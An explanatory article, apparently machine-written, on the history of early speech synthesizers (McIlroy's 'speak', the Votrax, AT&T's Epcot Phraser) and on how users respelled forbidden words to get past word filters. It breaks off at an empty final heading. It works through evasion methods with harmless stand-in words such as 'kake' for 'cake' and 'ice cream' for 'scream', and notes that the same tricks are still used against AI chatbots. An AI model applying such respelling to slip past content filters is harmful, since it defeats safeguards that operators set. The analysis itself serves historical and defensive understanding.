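# Making speech synthesizers say forbidden words: early workarounds and what they show about word filters

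## How early speech synthesizers read text aloud, and how a word filter works

Speech synthesis is the production of spoken sound by machine. Text-to-speech is the branch that starts from typed text, so the person typing decides what the machine says. From the 1980s on, members of the public could type into such machines, and some typed swear words. Operators responded with word filters, which are programs that compare text with a list of words and delete, mask or refuse any matches. Users got round the filters in two ways. Respelling changes the letters of a forbidden word so that it no longer matches the list but a listener or reader still recognises it. Rephrasing conveys the forbidden content in words that are each permitted. Users and operators later did the same in online chat and social media, and they still do with AI voices and chatbots.

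Respelling forbidden words was easy on early speech synthesizers because of how they converted letters to sounds, and because the filters checked only the letters.

### Fixed and unlimited vocabulary

Some talking machines of the period could not say a rude word, whatever the user typed. Speak & Spell, a spelling toy that Texas Instruments put on sale in 1978, had a fixed vocabulary of more than 200 words. According to *Speech synthesis*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, a professional speaker recorded the words and engineers compressed the recordings by linear predictive coding. This method discards the sound wave and keeps a few slowly changing numbers for pitch, loudness and the shape of the vocal tract, from which a chip rebuilds the voice. Each second of speech took only about 1,000 bits. Even so, the toy needed two memory chips of 128 kilobits each at a time when 16 kilobits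 was the state of the art, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame*. Together, the chips could hold about four minutes of speech. The toy needed no word filter because it could say only the words Texas Instruments had chosen to record.

The Votrax, a synthesizer made by a division of the Michigan company Federal Screw Works, stored individual speech sounds rather than whole words and strung them together on command. The Henry Ford's *Votrax Model 100, Type 'N Talk Text to Speech Synthesizer, 1981*, a museum record of a later home model, credits the invention to Richard Gagnon, who built the machine to cope with failing eyesight.

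Elovitz, Johnson and colleagues (1976), in *Automatic Translation of English Text to Phonetics by Means of Letter-to-Sound Rules*, describe the model VS-6, which they used at the US Naval Research Laboratory. It could produce 63 basic sounds at four levels of pitch. These sounds correspond roughly to the phonemes of English, its basic speech sounds, such as the one that begins both "cat" and "kite". The manufacturer's text, *4 ph Votrax*, gives the number of sounds as 61 and adds that a single eight-bit command selects both sound and pitch. By its rule of thumb, a word has about as many phonemes as letters, so a six-letter word takes about 50 bits. Storage was no longer a constraint, and the manufacturer could advertise a virtually unlimited vocabulary.

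The synthesizer also blended each sound into its neighbours, which matters for intelligibility. In *Reviving the 1973 Unix text to voice translator*, Spinellis (2021) tried to replace the hardware by playing recorded Votrax sounds one after another, but the result was almost unintelligible.

The Votrax could not read ordinary text, so when one arrived at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, its users had to feed it coded phonemes. The Bell Labs mathematician Doug McIlroy recalls this in *In Memoriam* (2018), a message to a Unix history mailing list. One colleague, Lee McMahon, became so fluent in the code that after a couple of days he typed out "It sounds better over the telephone" from his office, and everyone in the laboratory understood it. Most people found the coding tedious, so McIlroy wrote a program called "speak" that converted ordinary English text into phonemes.

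### McIlroy's "speak"

The program appeared in the manual of the Unix operating system from the Third Edition of early 1973 to the Sixth of 1975. Elovitz and colleagues describe its procedure as a series of attempts, each of which begins only when the one before has failed:

1. The program isolates a word and looks for it in a dictionary of about 100 exceptions.
2. It changes capitals to lower case, strips punctuation from both ends of the word, and looks again.
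3. It removes a final "s", changes a final "ie" to "y" where appropriate, and looks once more.
4. It applies letter-to-sound rules, which assign phonemes to letters or groups of letters.

Given the input "Islands!", the program finds no dictionary entry for that or for "islands", so it removes the final "s" and finds "island". McIlroy had listed this word because any sensible rule would sound its "s". Witten's textbook *Principles of Computer Speech* (1982) prints the full list of exceptions, which are mostly short, common words such as "are", "friday", "one", "who" and "women".

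The program uses rules to pronounce everything else. Each rule matches a fragment of a word, and the program applies the one that matches the longest fragment. A word that begins with "ph" gets an "f" sound because the program checks the entry for "ph" before the one for "p". After each match, the program moves on to the rest of the word. Some of McIlroy's rules also rewrite the input. The rule for "qu" produces a "k" sound and changes the "u" to a "w", so the rule for "war" then gives the correct vowel in "quart".

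The program had to handle silent "e" separately. Silent "e" lengthens the vowel before it, as in "bite" against "bit", but a suffix may hide it ("lonely") or remove it ("biting"). Witten explains that the program therefore marked suffixes, and likely joints in compound words, before it applied the rules for fragments. It sometimes got the joints wrong, missing the one in "fencepost" and inserting a false one in "Pamela". McIlroy remembers that a colleague tested the new program with the single word "oarlock" and declared it a success, but adds that "coworker" would have come out as "cow orker".

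If the rules also fail, "speak" spells the word out character by character. According to its manual page, *speak* (1975), unspellable words produce a burp.

The recovered program still runs. In an exchange preserved in Stevens (2014), *Getting Unix v5 to talk*, Mark Longridge typed "computer" and got back eight codes: k, a0, m, p, E2, U1, t, er. The numbered codes are variants of the Votrax's vowels. The word has eight letters, so it fits the manufacturer's rule of thumb exactly.

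The program had more than 750 rules, including 100 for whole words, 580 for word fragments and 70 for letters, yet they took up only 11,000 bytes. A rival system at MIT relied on a dictionary of 11,000 words, with about 400 letter-to-sound rules as a fallback. One of its designers estimated that a dictionary of 32,000 words would need about four million bits, or half a million bytes. Small computers of the 1970s could not spare that much memory for speech, so pronunciation by rule became the practical choice.

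### One ordinary word and one invented word

To see how well rules alone would work, Elovitz and colleagues dropped the separate dictionary and wrote 329 letter-to-sound rules, about a sixth of which deal with single words. Each rule has the form A[B]C=D, which means that the letters B are pronounced D when A is on their left and C is on their right. The program scans a word from left to right. At each letter, it goes down the list of rules for that letter, applies the first one that fits, outputs the phonemes and moves past the letters the rule covered. The last rule for a letter is usually an unconditional default, so a string of ordinary letters always gets some pronunciation.

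A few years later John Wasser, at Digital Equipment Corporation, circulated a version of these rules in the programming language C under the title *New version of English-to-Phoneme program!* (1985). With his listing anyone can follow a word through by hand. Here is "cake":

- **C.** One rule gives C the sound of "s" before E, I or Y. The next letter is A, so that rule fails, as do the other special cases, and the default gives "k".
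- **A.** The first fourteen rules for A fail. The fifteenth fits. It requires that only consonants stand between the start of the word and the A, and that one consonant, then E, I or Y, then the end of the word follow. It gives EY, the code for the vowel of "gate".
- **K.** A rule silences K before N at the start of a word, as in "knee". It does not apply, and the default gives "k".
- **E.** The very first rule for E makes it silent at the end of a word that already has a vowel.

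The output is k-EY-k, which is correct. The program can also pronounce "blick", which is not an English word. B and L get their default sounds. None of the 27 special cases for I applies, so the program uses the default IH, the vowel of "bit". A separate rule turns the letters CK into a single "k". The output is b-l-IH-k, which rhymes with "brick".

The procedure never checks whether "blick" is a real word. This was the great advantage of letter-to-sound rules, since a machine that reads arbitrary text will encounter surnames, place names, brand names and typing errors. But it also means that the rules turn "kake" into exactly the same phonemes as "cake", and most English sounds can be spelled in several ways.

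### How well the rules worked

The Navy team developed the rules by trial and error. They had the synthesizer speak thousands of common words, sorted the mistakes by type and looked for a letter pattern behind each group. Their starting set had no rule for "ea", which sounds different in "great", "heart", "ready", "sea" and "earth". About half of the words with "ea" had the long sound of "sea", so they made that the rule. A later rule for "ead" corrected "ready" but made the synthesizer mispronounce "bead". Over three versions of the rules, the share of the thousand most common words pronounced correctly rose from 44% to 70% and then to 87%.

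McIlroy reported that "speak" performed satisfactorily on 97% of the 2,000 most common words in the Brown Corpus, a million-word collection of American English, and on 88% of a sample of the rest. The Navy's rules correctly pronounced about 90% of the words in running text, where "the" counts every time it occurs, and an estimated 66% to 69% when each distinct word counts once. Summaries of the Navy's result usually give the 90% figure.

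| | McIlroy's "speak" | Navy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | more than 750 | 329 |
| 2,000 commonest words, weighted by frequency | 97% | 95% |
| 2,000 commonest words, each counted once | not reported | 85% |
| Sample of rarer words | 88% | 65% |

Witten treats McIlroy's 97% as weighted by frequency, so the two systems were close on common words. The gap on rare words is probably smaller than it looks. The Navy sample came from the rarest words in the corpus, those that occur once or twice in a million, while McIlroy drew on all words outside the 2,000 most common. The Navy team also scored against a pronouncing dictionary, and McIlroy did not say what he counted as satisfactory.

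Listeners made up for much of what the rules got wrong. Most words the Navy's rules mispronounced contained a single error that a listener could easily correct. McIlroy noticed that people got used to poor synthetic speech as they do to a foreign accent. An approximate pronunciation was usually good enough, including for respelled swear words.

### What a word filter does

An operator can keep a word out of a machine with a fixed vocabulary by leaving it out of the memory. This does not work with "speak". Its manual page describes a command that deletes a word's entry from the vocabulary, but "speak" uses rules to pronounce any word without an entry. The operator needs a separate check on the text to stop the word before the rules are applied. AT&T asked McIlroy for such a check when it put "speak" on public display at Epcot, the Disney park in Florida.

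To specify a word filter completely, one has to settle four things.

A word filter checks text against a list, which can be a blocklist that stops only the strings it contains or an allowlist that lets only those strings through. The two differ most in how they treat a string that nobody thought of in advance, which a blocklist passes and an allowlist stops.

The operator must also choose how the filter compares text with the list. Whole-word matching splits the text at spaces and punctuation and checks whether any piece is identical to an entry. Substring matching looks for the entry anywhere in the text, including inside longer words. If "cake" is forbidden, whole-word matching misses "cakes" and "cupcake" unless the operator lists them too. Substring matching catches both, but also catches "pancake", which the operator may not want to block. With either method, the program should first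 remove trivial differences by converting the text to a standard form, because a computer treats "Cake" and "cake" as different strings. This is called normalization. The second and third steps of "speak" do a modest amount of it by removing capitals, punctuation and a final "s", although McIlroy included them to find pronunciations.

The filter's last step is to act on a match. Deletion removes only the matched word, so "I like cake today" becomes "I like today". Masking replaces the word with something such as a row of asterisks on a screen or a tone in speech. Refusal rejects the whole message. Users can tell from a refusal or a mask that something in the message was on the list. They may mistake a deletion in the middle of a spoken sentence for a fault in the machine, at least until they try the same word again.

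The table shows how three filters against "cake" would treat four messages. The allowlist in the last column contains common English words except "cake".

| Message | Blocklist, whole word | Blocklist, substring | Allowlist, whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| I like cake | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| I like pancakes | passes | stopped | passes |
| I like kake | passes | passes | stopped |
| I like Mr Blick | passes | passes | stopped |

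Neither blocklist stops "kake", because both compare letters and "kake" is spelled differently from the forbidden word. The allowlist stops it, but also stops Mr Blick. Stopping harmless text by mistake, as the substring filter does with the pancakes and the allowlist does with Mr Blick, is called overblocking.

### Precision and recall

A filter can flag harmless messages or miss offensive ones, so one number is not enough to describe how well it works. The two usual measures, precision and recall, come from information retrieval research. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive messages that the filter flags.

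Suppose that users send 1,000 messages, of which 50 are offensive. The filter flags 40, and 20 of those turn out to be offensive. Then:

- precision = 20 / 40 = 50%
- recall = 20 / 50 = 40%

Half of the messages the filter flagged were harmless, and it missed 30 offensive ones. Its overall accuracy is misleading. The filter correctly flagged 20 messages and correctly passed 930, so it was right in 95% of cases, but a filter that never flagged anything would also score 95%, because 950 of the messages were harmless.

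An operator can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision, or the reverse. Suppose that a longer list, or a switch from matching whole words to matching substrings, raises the number of flagged messages from 40 to 90, and 35 of the 90 are offensive. Recall rises to 70% and precision falls to 39%. Which filter is better depends on how much harm a missed swear word does compared with a wrongly blocked message. At an exhibit full of children, the operator may reasonably prefer the broader filter. In a chat service that people use for daily business, wrongly blocking 55 of every 1,000 messages would be hard to defend.

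Precision also depends on how often people type offensive messages. If only 5 messages in 1,000 are offensive, and the original filter, unchanged, still catches 40% of them and wrongly flags about 2% of the harmless ones, it flags 2 offensive messages and 21 harmless ones. Its precision drops from 50% to about 9%.

Recall is harder to measure because somebody has to read a sample of the messages the filter let through to find the offensive ones it missed. It is also less stable when users are trying to get past the filter. A recall of 40% applies to the spellings people used on the day of the count, and they switch to others once they learn which ones the filter stops.

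## The talking computer at Epcot and its list of forbidden words

Disney's EPCOT Center, which opened in October 1982, had a communications exhibition called FutureCom. The Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, sponsored it. *CommuniCore East and West at EPCOT Center*, a page on the fan site Walt Dated World, lists among its attractions the Phraser, a computer that spoke the words visitors typed.

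Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, described the machine in a 1983 magazine feature, *EPCOT*. In it, a young man thinks for a while, types the tongue twister about Peter Piper and grins defiantly. A deep voice warbles the sentence back to him, and he walks away amazed and a little defeated. The writer may have made the scene up, but people do try to catch talking machines out, and a swear word serves that purpose as well as a tongue twister.

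Staff at Bell Labs had themselves made a speech synthesizer swear. Jon Steinhart was a summer student there when the Unix group got its Votrax. In *Talk about some interesting things about Dennis*, Steinhart (2019) recalls being at the food machines on the sixth floor one night when he heard a mechanical voice repeating a single swear word. He followed the sound to a door marked UNIX in black tape and found Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, the two main developers of Unix, making the synthesizer swear. Steinhart (2022) gives much the same account in *Coastal cultures, collaboration, creativity and Sun vs DEC*, though in 2019 he had warned that some details might be off. McIlroy replied to the 2022 account that the two men were probably trying out different spellings.

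### Twenty words on a vice president's letterhead

McIlroy recalled in 2018 that AT&T worried visitors would enter bad words and everyone nearby would hear them. The company asked whether he could filter the words out, and he said he could if somebody gave him a list. The list came on the letterhead of the vice president for public relations and contained perhaps twenty words.

That office had asked a computing laboratory for help before. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Malcolm Douglas (Doug) McIlroy* (2019), McIlroy says the public relations vice president had the Unix group typeset the chief executive's speeches in large letters because the chief executive did not like to wear glasses.

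AT&T's public relations office and McIlroy divided the work in a way that determined what kind of filter the company got. The company was worried about sounds, but the office sent a list of spellings, presumably without knowing how the program pronounced them. McIlroy did know, but he had offered to block whatever words he was told to. Nobody was responsible for checking what else would sound like a word on the list.

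McIlroy heard second-hand that girls typed the names of people they knew, while boys typed swear words, heard nothing and announced that the machine did not know them. McIlroy (2022) adds that the swear words were among the few words stored in it. "Speak" used rules to pronounce all but about a hundred words and had no record of most names, but McIlroy had to enter a swear word into the machine to silence it.

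He had put in only the spellings on the list. By his account of 2018, the machine would "happily pronounce phonetic misspellings".

### How far to trust the story

Four descriptions of the machine are relevant to the story. The fourth is by Eric Wayte, a park visitor, who replied to McIlroy's 2018 message on the same mailing list about half an hour later.

| | *EPCOT*, 1983 | McIlroy, 2018 | McIlroy, 2022 | Wayte, 2018 |
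|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors typed and the machine spoke | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AT&T asked for a filter | not mentioned | yes | yes | not mentioned |
| Sender of the list | not mentioned | vice president for public relations | an AT&T vice president | not mentioned |
| Length of the list | not mentioned | perhaps twenty words | not given | not mentioned |
| Ways to make it swear | not mentioned | phonetic misspellings | misspellings not blocked | did it, gives no method |

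Everything known about the filter comes from one man, writing 36 and 39 years after the park opened. The magazine article doesn't mention the list, but that isn't evidence against his account, because a company feature about the fun of technology would be unlikely to bring up swearing. Its writer says the computer could speak "almost anything" typed into it. The word "almost" might refer to the list, but it might equally be ordinary caution.

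In a brief message, Wayte remembers playing with the machine and getting it to say bad words. He calls it the Phraser, a name McIlroy never uses. The identification is fairly safe, because the Phraser is the only exhibit in Walt Dated World's inventory of FutureCom that spoke what visitors typed. His memory is weaker evidence for the workaround, because he had just read McIlroy's account, including the misspellings. He may have respelled a word, but he may also have typed one that was not on the list, or visited before the filter was in place.

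Another of McIlroy's stories suggests how his memories change. In the 2018 message, someone playing with the Votrax one evening noticed a night janitor listening from the corridor and typed an order for him to get back to work, and the janitor fled. McIlroy had also told the story decades closer to the event, in *A Research UNIX Reader*, his history of the system's manuals from 1971 to 1986. That version calls the listener a "hapless lounger" outside the laboratory door and words the synthesizer's sentence differently, but the main events are the same. If his Epcot story changed in the same way, the request, the letter and the short list are probably accurate, and the figure of twenty is approximate.

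McIlroy knew some parts of the Epcot story first-hand and heard others from someone else. He received the letter and wrote the filter, so his statement that he had not blocked misspellings is better evidence than what he heard about boys and girls in Florida. He does not say who told him about the children, how many children that person saw, or whether the neat division between the sexes was an observation or a joke.

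Nobody can check the details now. McIlroy threw the letter away by mistake when he cleared out his office at Bell Labs. The building that housed FutureCom closed on January 31, 1994, and the Lost Media Wiki's *CommuniCore* lists the Phraser among the programs that have since gone missing.

### Whether the Phraser ran "speak"

McIlroy states without qualification that AT&T installed "speak" at Epcot. The magazine article credits "Bell Labs' latest speech synthesizer and newest software", which would be an odd description of "speak" and the Votrax. "Speak" was more than nine years old when the park opened, and another company made the Votrax.

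The surviving code does not settle the matter. Spinellis recounts that the source was lost for years and that even McIlroy had no copy. In 2011 Jonathan Gevaryahu found most of it in the unallocated space of an old disk, among deleted files that had not been overwritten. The disk held the Sixth Edition of Unix, from 1975, so the recovered program is too early to include anything McIlroy added for Epcot.

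A footnote McIlroy supplied for his Computer History Museum interview suggests how both descriptions could be true. Joe Olive, a speech researcher at Bell Labs, built a standalone synthesizer that used a more sophisticated, dictionary-based method and fell back on "speak" when that method failed. McIlroy took one of these machines to Australia for a demonstration in 1982, the year EPCOT Center opened. According to an archived Bell Labs page, Olive had worked during the 1970s on concatenative synthesis, which joins stored pieces of speech. Such a machine would have fit the magazine's description and still contained "speak".

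No source places Olive's synthesizer at Epcot, and one of McIlroy's remarks is evidence against it. He says that the swear words were among the few words the Phraser knew, which doesn't fit a machine with a large dictionary. He may have been thinking only of "speak". It is also quite possible that the exhibit ran "speak" on a Votrax and that a company magazine called it the newest thing available.

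Which machine it was makes little difference to the workaround. An English dictionary has no entry for "kake", so on Olive's synthesizer the dictionary method would have failed and McIlroy's rules would have handled the word.

### How the block may have worked

McIlroy never explained how he built the filter, so this account is inferred from how "speak" worked. Someone could have blocked the twenty words without changing the program by adding each one to its vocabulary with a pause in place of phonemes. According to the program's manual page, *SPEAK(VI)* (1975), an operator could give a word its own string of phonemes, save the vocabulary to a file and load it again later. Deleting a swear word from the vocabulary would not have worked, because "speak" would then have used its rules to pronounce it.

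Suppose again that "cake" is the forbidden word. Because of how "speak" looks words up, one silent entry for "cake" would also have blocked "Cake!" and probably "cakes", though the "s" might have left a stray hiss. It would not have blocked "pancake" or "kake".

McIlroy could also have put the filter in front of "speak". Unix users routinely chained small programs together so that the output of one became the input of the next. McIlroy writes in his history of the manuals that Thompson had already used "speak" this way. Thompson made a talking calculator by writing "number", a program that turned figures into words, and placing it between a desk calculator program and "speak". A program that dropped twenty words would have fitted in the same place. The remark about the few words the machine knew fits the silent entries better, but it is weak evidence for choosing between the two methods.

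With either method, the gap would have been harder to notice because "Speak" always inserted a little silence between words. If a visitor put a forbidden word in the middle of a sentence, the machine would have paused slightly longer than usual and carried on. McIlroy thinks the silences between words are why some non-native speakers of English found the Votrax easier to understand than real people.

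### Whether the filter failed

The filter did not stop visitors from making the Phraser swear. McIlroy knew that anyone who could think of another spelling of a forbidden word had a good chance of getting the machine to say it.

Most people at an exhibit do not try very hard to make the computer say a forbidden word. A casual user types the plain spelling and moves on when nothing happens, while a determined user keeps trying until the computer says the word. The same child might do either, depending on the length of the queue and whether a parent is watching. A short list of plain spellings is therefore enough to stop almost all casual users.

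If the report about the boys is true, the filter worked very well on them. They thought the computer had a limited vocabulary and didn't realize that it was blocking certain words. Children who know that a machine is blocking words may see it as a challenge, but they have less reason to look for a way around the filter if they think the words are missing from its vocabulary.

A determined child who mistakenly thought a swear word was missing from the machine's vocabulary could also have found the workaround without knowing there was a filter. Early synthesizers mispronounced many names, and the natural remedy was to type a name the way it sounded. The child could have tried the same thing with the swear word.

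Nobody counted how often either happened, so the filter's recall is unknown. Its precision was probably high, because a list of twenty whole words blocks very little harmless text unless one of them is also a surname or nickname. If one was, a girl testing her friends' names may have found a name the machine would not say, but this cannot be known without the letter.

AT&T may also have wanted the filter so that it could show it had tried to stop the exhibit from swearing at families, even if some swear words still got through. Without a filter, any child could have made the AT&T-sponsored machine swear on the first try, and the company would have had no good answer to an angry parent. The filter meant that visitors had to misspell a swear word deliberately to hear it, and most parents would then blame the visitor. No record survives of what the vice president had in mind, so this is a guess,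 but it would explain why public relations drew up the list and why twenty words seemed enough.

The only evidence about the result is McIlroy's remark that, fortunately, nobody ever complained that he had not blocked misspellings. The remark is little evidence of what the Phraser said, because an offended parent would have gone to the staff in Florida, and McIlroy would have heard about it only if someone wanted the program changed. It is better evidence of what AT&T would tolerate, since the company, as far as he remembered, never came back to ask for more.

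There was little reason to lengthen the Phraser's list of forbidden words. A spoken swear word was over in a second, and the boy who typed it could have shouted it himself. A longer list also wouldn't have done much to stop determined users, since other misspellings would still have worked.

### Other talking machines that children made swear

Children did not need a workaround on at least one home machine of the period. Magnavox sold a speech module, The Voice, for its Odyssey2 video game console. Because the console had a keyboard, the company could also offer a cartridge that spoke whatever the owner typed. According to Jalopnik's *Let's Compare The Most Popular Video-Game Speech Modules Of The 1980s*, what children really wanted from a talking computer was to make it say bad words over and over, and this cartridge let them.

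Magnavox was selling to families with young children. Another cartridge for the same module was a spelling game for ages six to ten (Linzmayer, 1983). The manual for the typing cartridge, *Type and Tell*, includes a game in which players take turns making words and sentences out of the sounds of single letters and numbers. The cartridge had no list of forbidden words, but the game would have given children useful practice at getting around one.

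It is unknown whether Magnavox considered a filter, but it needed one less than AT&T did. Usually only the child who typed the word and others in the living room heard an Odyssey2 swear, and a parent who objected could take the cartridge away. At Epcot the listeners were strangers, and the sponsor could not choose who used the keyboard.

About ten years later, Creative Labs tried a different response with Dr. Sbaitso, a program that demonstrated the voices of its Sound Blaster sound card. The program played a psychiatrist and answered the user on screen and aloud. It mostly rephrased what the user had typed, but certain key phrases triggered special replies. Players remember that repeated swearing caused a mock breakdown with a dramatic "Parity Error", the message computers of the time gave when their memory was faulty. Gizmodo's *Dr Sbaitso Will Listen To You* mentions that people spent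 their time trying to trigger this error and to make the doctor pronounce obscenities.

Users enjoyed the breakdown and tried to cause it, so it was a poor deterrent. That did no harm in a program meant to entertain the owner of a new sound card. At Epcot, a similar display would probably have attracted more boys to the keyboard. When the Phraser stayed silent, they had nothing to show their friends.

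## Respelling in speech synthesis: why one sound has many spellings

A list of forbidden spellings, such as the one AT&T sent McIlroy, can stop a synthesizer from saying a word only if no other spelling produces the same sound, which is almost never true in English.

Two symbols are enough to state the problem exactly. Let P be the function that turns a typed string into the phonemes the machine speaks, and let B be the set of blocked strings. The machine says a forbidden word whenever someone types a string s for which

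P(s) = P(b) for some b in B.

However, the filter stops s only if s itself is in B. It lets through every string outside B that is pronounced the same as a string in B. For "cake", it lets through "kake" and any other respelling that the machine reads as k-EY-k.

A synthesizer of this kind gives each spelling exactly one pronunciation, even when people use more than one. When Elovitz and colleagues added a rule for "ead", their program switched from one acceptable pronunciation of "lead" to the other. Any number of spellings can share a pronunciation, however, and the conversion does not preserve the original spelling. The Navy's program converted letters to phonemes, then phonemes to Votrax codes. The second pass used only the phonemes, so it could not distinguish "kake" from "cake".

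A synthesizer can say a respelled word such as "kake" only because it will pronounce strings that nobody has listed. *Automatic Spelling-to-Sound Conversion*, a chapter in the casebook *Computation in Linguistics*, considers a machine that would look up every word in a stored dictionary and return a "no match" signal for anything else, including "kake". The only alternative spellings it could pronounce would be real words that sound alike, such as "bear" and "bare". But to recognise 96% of the words in ordinary text, it would need 50,000 to 60,000 entries, with "loved", "lovers" and "lovingly" stored separately, and it would fail on "dendrite" until somebody added it. Divay and Vitale's *Grapheme-Phoneme Translation* describes a dictionary lookup that comes before the letter-to-sound rules, but a respelled word still reaches the rules, as it does on Olive's synthesizer.

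### How many spellings each English sound has

In an ideal alphabet, every phoneme would have one spelling, so a list of spellings would also be a list of sounds. Hawaiian, Finnish and Italian come close to this, according to *Searching Linguistics for Cues for the Teaching of Spelling* (Hodges and Rudorf, 1965). English does not, because it borrowed words with their foreign spellings, changed the pronunciation of others without changing the letters, and kept some spellings that printers and dictionary makers introduced by accident.

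Hodges and Rudorf worked on a Stanford University project that tested how far sound determines spelling. The team gave a computer the pronunciations of about 17,000 words, along with rules for choosing letters according to a phoneme's position, its stress and its neighbours. The program spelled 49% of the words correctly. It chose the right letters for 89.6% of individual phonemes, but a word is correct only if every phoneme in it is. If the errors were independent, a six-phoneme word would be spelled correctly about 52% of the time (0.896 to the sixth power).

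Paul Hanna, who directed the project, and his colleagues published the full counts in 1966, in a government document of 1,716 pages. Fry (2004), in *Phonics*, reduced them to a few tables, leaving out any spelling that represents a given sound in fewer than ten of the 17,310 words. Brooks (2015), in *The graphemes of written English*, included even spellings found in a single word, and counted 543 pairings of letters with sounds for the 44 phonemes of British English, or about twelve per phoneme.

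| Sound | Spellings in Fry | Spellings in Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| "k" | 6 | 18 |
| vowel of "cake" | 9 | 24 |
| vowel of "keep" | 12 | 17 |
| vowel of "cat" | 2 | 6 |
| "f" | 3 | 9 |
| "b" | 2 | 5 |
| "h" | 1 | 3 |

Fry's figures are somewhat low for this purpose because the Stanford word list omitted slang, trade names, foreign words and rare words. Brooks's are somewhat high because they include spellings that few people would think of when respelling a word, such as using the "ao" in "gaol" to respell "cake".

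### Eighty spellings of "cake"

The number of candidate spellings of a word is the product of the numbers for its sounds. For "cake", Fry's counts give 6 × 9 × 6 = 324 and Brooks's give 18 × 24 × 18 = 7,776. A more cautious estimate uses only spellings that a determined child might try:

- four for the first sound: c, k, q, ch
- five for the vowel: a with a silent e at the end of the word, ai, ay, ei, eigh
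- four for the last sound: k, ck, c, q

That makes 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 candidate spellings, including "cake" itself. If each of the twenty words on the vice president's list had as many, the list would grow to 1,600 entries.

"Cake" has more possible spellings than many words because its consonants and its vowel can all be spelled many ways. By Fry's counts, "hat" has only 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 possible spellings.

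Under the rules that Wasser circulated, 38 of the 80 candidate spellings are pronounced k-EY-k. The table shows how many of the four possible endings work with each combination of spellings for the first sound and the vowel.

| First letters | a…e | ai | ay | ei | eigh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| k | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| q | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
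| ch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The failures have definite causes, and several of them produce some other word:

| Typed | Phonemes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| kake | k-EY-k | "cake" |
| caik | k-EY-k | "cake" |
| kayk | k-EY-k | "cake" |
| keighk | k-EY-k | "cake" |
| cace | k-EY-s | "case", because C before E is "s" |
| ceighk | s-EY-k | "sake", for the same reason |
| keik | k-IY-k | rhymes with "seek", because EI has the vowel of "ceiling" |
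| cacke | k-AE-k | rhymes with "back", because two consonants stand between the A and the E |
| chake | CH-EY-k | begins like "chair" |

So the rule writers unintentionally decided which respellings would work. The spelling "keik" doesn't produce "cake", although English spells the same vowel with "ei" in "veil". "Qaqe" does, despite looking like nothing in English, because a default rule turns any Q without a U into "k". Elovitz and colleagues found that this rule applied to only two of the 8,000 most common words in their corpus. Yet 21 of the 38 working spellings of "cake" depend on it.

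Another default makes an H silent unless it stands before a vowel, so "caikh", "caikhh" and the same word with ten more Hs all give k-EY-k. Likewise, "haht" and "hahht" both come out as "hat", although the product for that word was only eight. The number of respellings is therefore infinite in principle, though a real machine accepts only a limited number of letters at a time.

A visitor would need only one respelling that works. Someone who tried the 79 respellings of "cake" in random order, without repeats, would hear the word after 2.1 attempts on average, since 37 of them work. In practice it would probably take fewer, because most people first think of something like "kake". The machine also pronounces each failure aloud, so the user can hear which part went wrong. Someone who types "keik" and hears the vowel of "seek" knows to change only the vowel.

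### Near matches

The condition P(s) = P(b) is stricter than it needs to be, because a listener can hear a word that the machine did not quite say. McIlroy recalls that many spellings were indistinguishable out of context on the Votrax. For example, "cheap, cheat, cheek, chief" was hard to tell from "cheep" repeated four times. "Cheap" and "cheep" are pronounced the same. The other three words end in a "t", "k" or "f" sound instead of "p", and the synthesizer did not make these consonants distinct enough for a listener to be sure which one it was.

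When a sound could be more than one word, the listener's expectations decide which one they hear. If a boy at the Phraser had typed three swear words in front of his friends and then produced a fourth with the wrong final consonant, they would very likely have heard the swear word anyway. A parent walking past, not expecting one, might have heard an ordinary word or a noise. The same output could therefore be a swear word to some people in the room and not to others, and no list of forbidden words can account for that difference.

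Near matches also include harmless words. If "cake" is forbidden and the final consonant is unclear, listeners could mistake "cape" or "Kate" for it. Some of the girls who typed their friends' names at Epcot presumably had a friend called Kate, and an operator who blocked these words would have stopped them from typing her name.

Doubled letters are a milder case. The Navy's rules silence the second L in "ll" and the first S in "ss", but have no such rule for K, so "kkake" gets an extra "k" sound at the start. Elovitz and colleagues did not count doubled consonants as errors when they scored their system, which suggests they thought the doubling mattered little to listeners. A program that compared phoneme strings exactly would still treat "kkake" and "cake" as different.

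### Words that form across a space

So far each respelling has been a single string, but speech does not have to keep its words apart as print does. Suppose that the list forbids "scream". Under Wasser's version of the rules, "I scream" and "ice cream" come out like this:

- I scream: AY, pause, s-k-r-IY-m
- ice cream: AY-s, pause, k-r-IY-m

"I scream" and "ice cream" have the same six phonemes in the same order and differ only in where the pause falls. A filter that blocks the word "scream" misses "ice cream" if it matches whole words. Substring matching misses it too, even if the filter first removes the space, because "icecream" does not contain the string "scream".

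Wasser's rules, like "speak", put a short silence between words, so a listener would normally have heard "ice cream" as two words divided in the usual place. This pause gave the early machines some protection against the method. People run their words together in ordinary speech, so the method becomes easier as synthesizers imitate them more closely and the divisions between words become harder to hear.

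A space can also break up a blocked word. If the list contains "cupcake" but not "cake", a filter that matches whole words lets "cup cake" through. The Navy's rules give "cup cake" the same phonemes as "cupcake", with a short silence in the middle. The trick fails when the break falls inside a syllable, because the rules use neighbouring letters to choose a sound. "Ca ke" comes out as something like "kuh kee".

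### Why respelling is easier in speech than in print

People also respell words to get them past filters in written text, but there the reader has to work out what the writer meant. Readers will not recognise a respelling that strays too far from the original, or understand one that relies on a convention they do not know.

A speech synthesizer sounds out the respelling for its listeners. If somebody types "keighkhh", which most people would puzzle over on a page, everyone within earshot hears "cake" as clearly as if the user had spelled it correctly. Listeners don't need to be able to read or to know that someone has got round a filter. At Epcot they would have included small children, whom AT&T presumably most wanted to protect.

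An operator who filters text for human readers can expect most evasions to resemble the original word, but a string typed into a speech synthesizer can look nothing like the word and still sound exactly like it. The user only has to find a string that P turns into the right sounds, and can learn what P does by typing and listening.

### Adding the misspellings to the list

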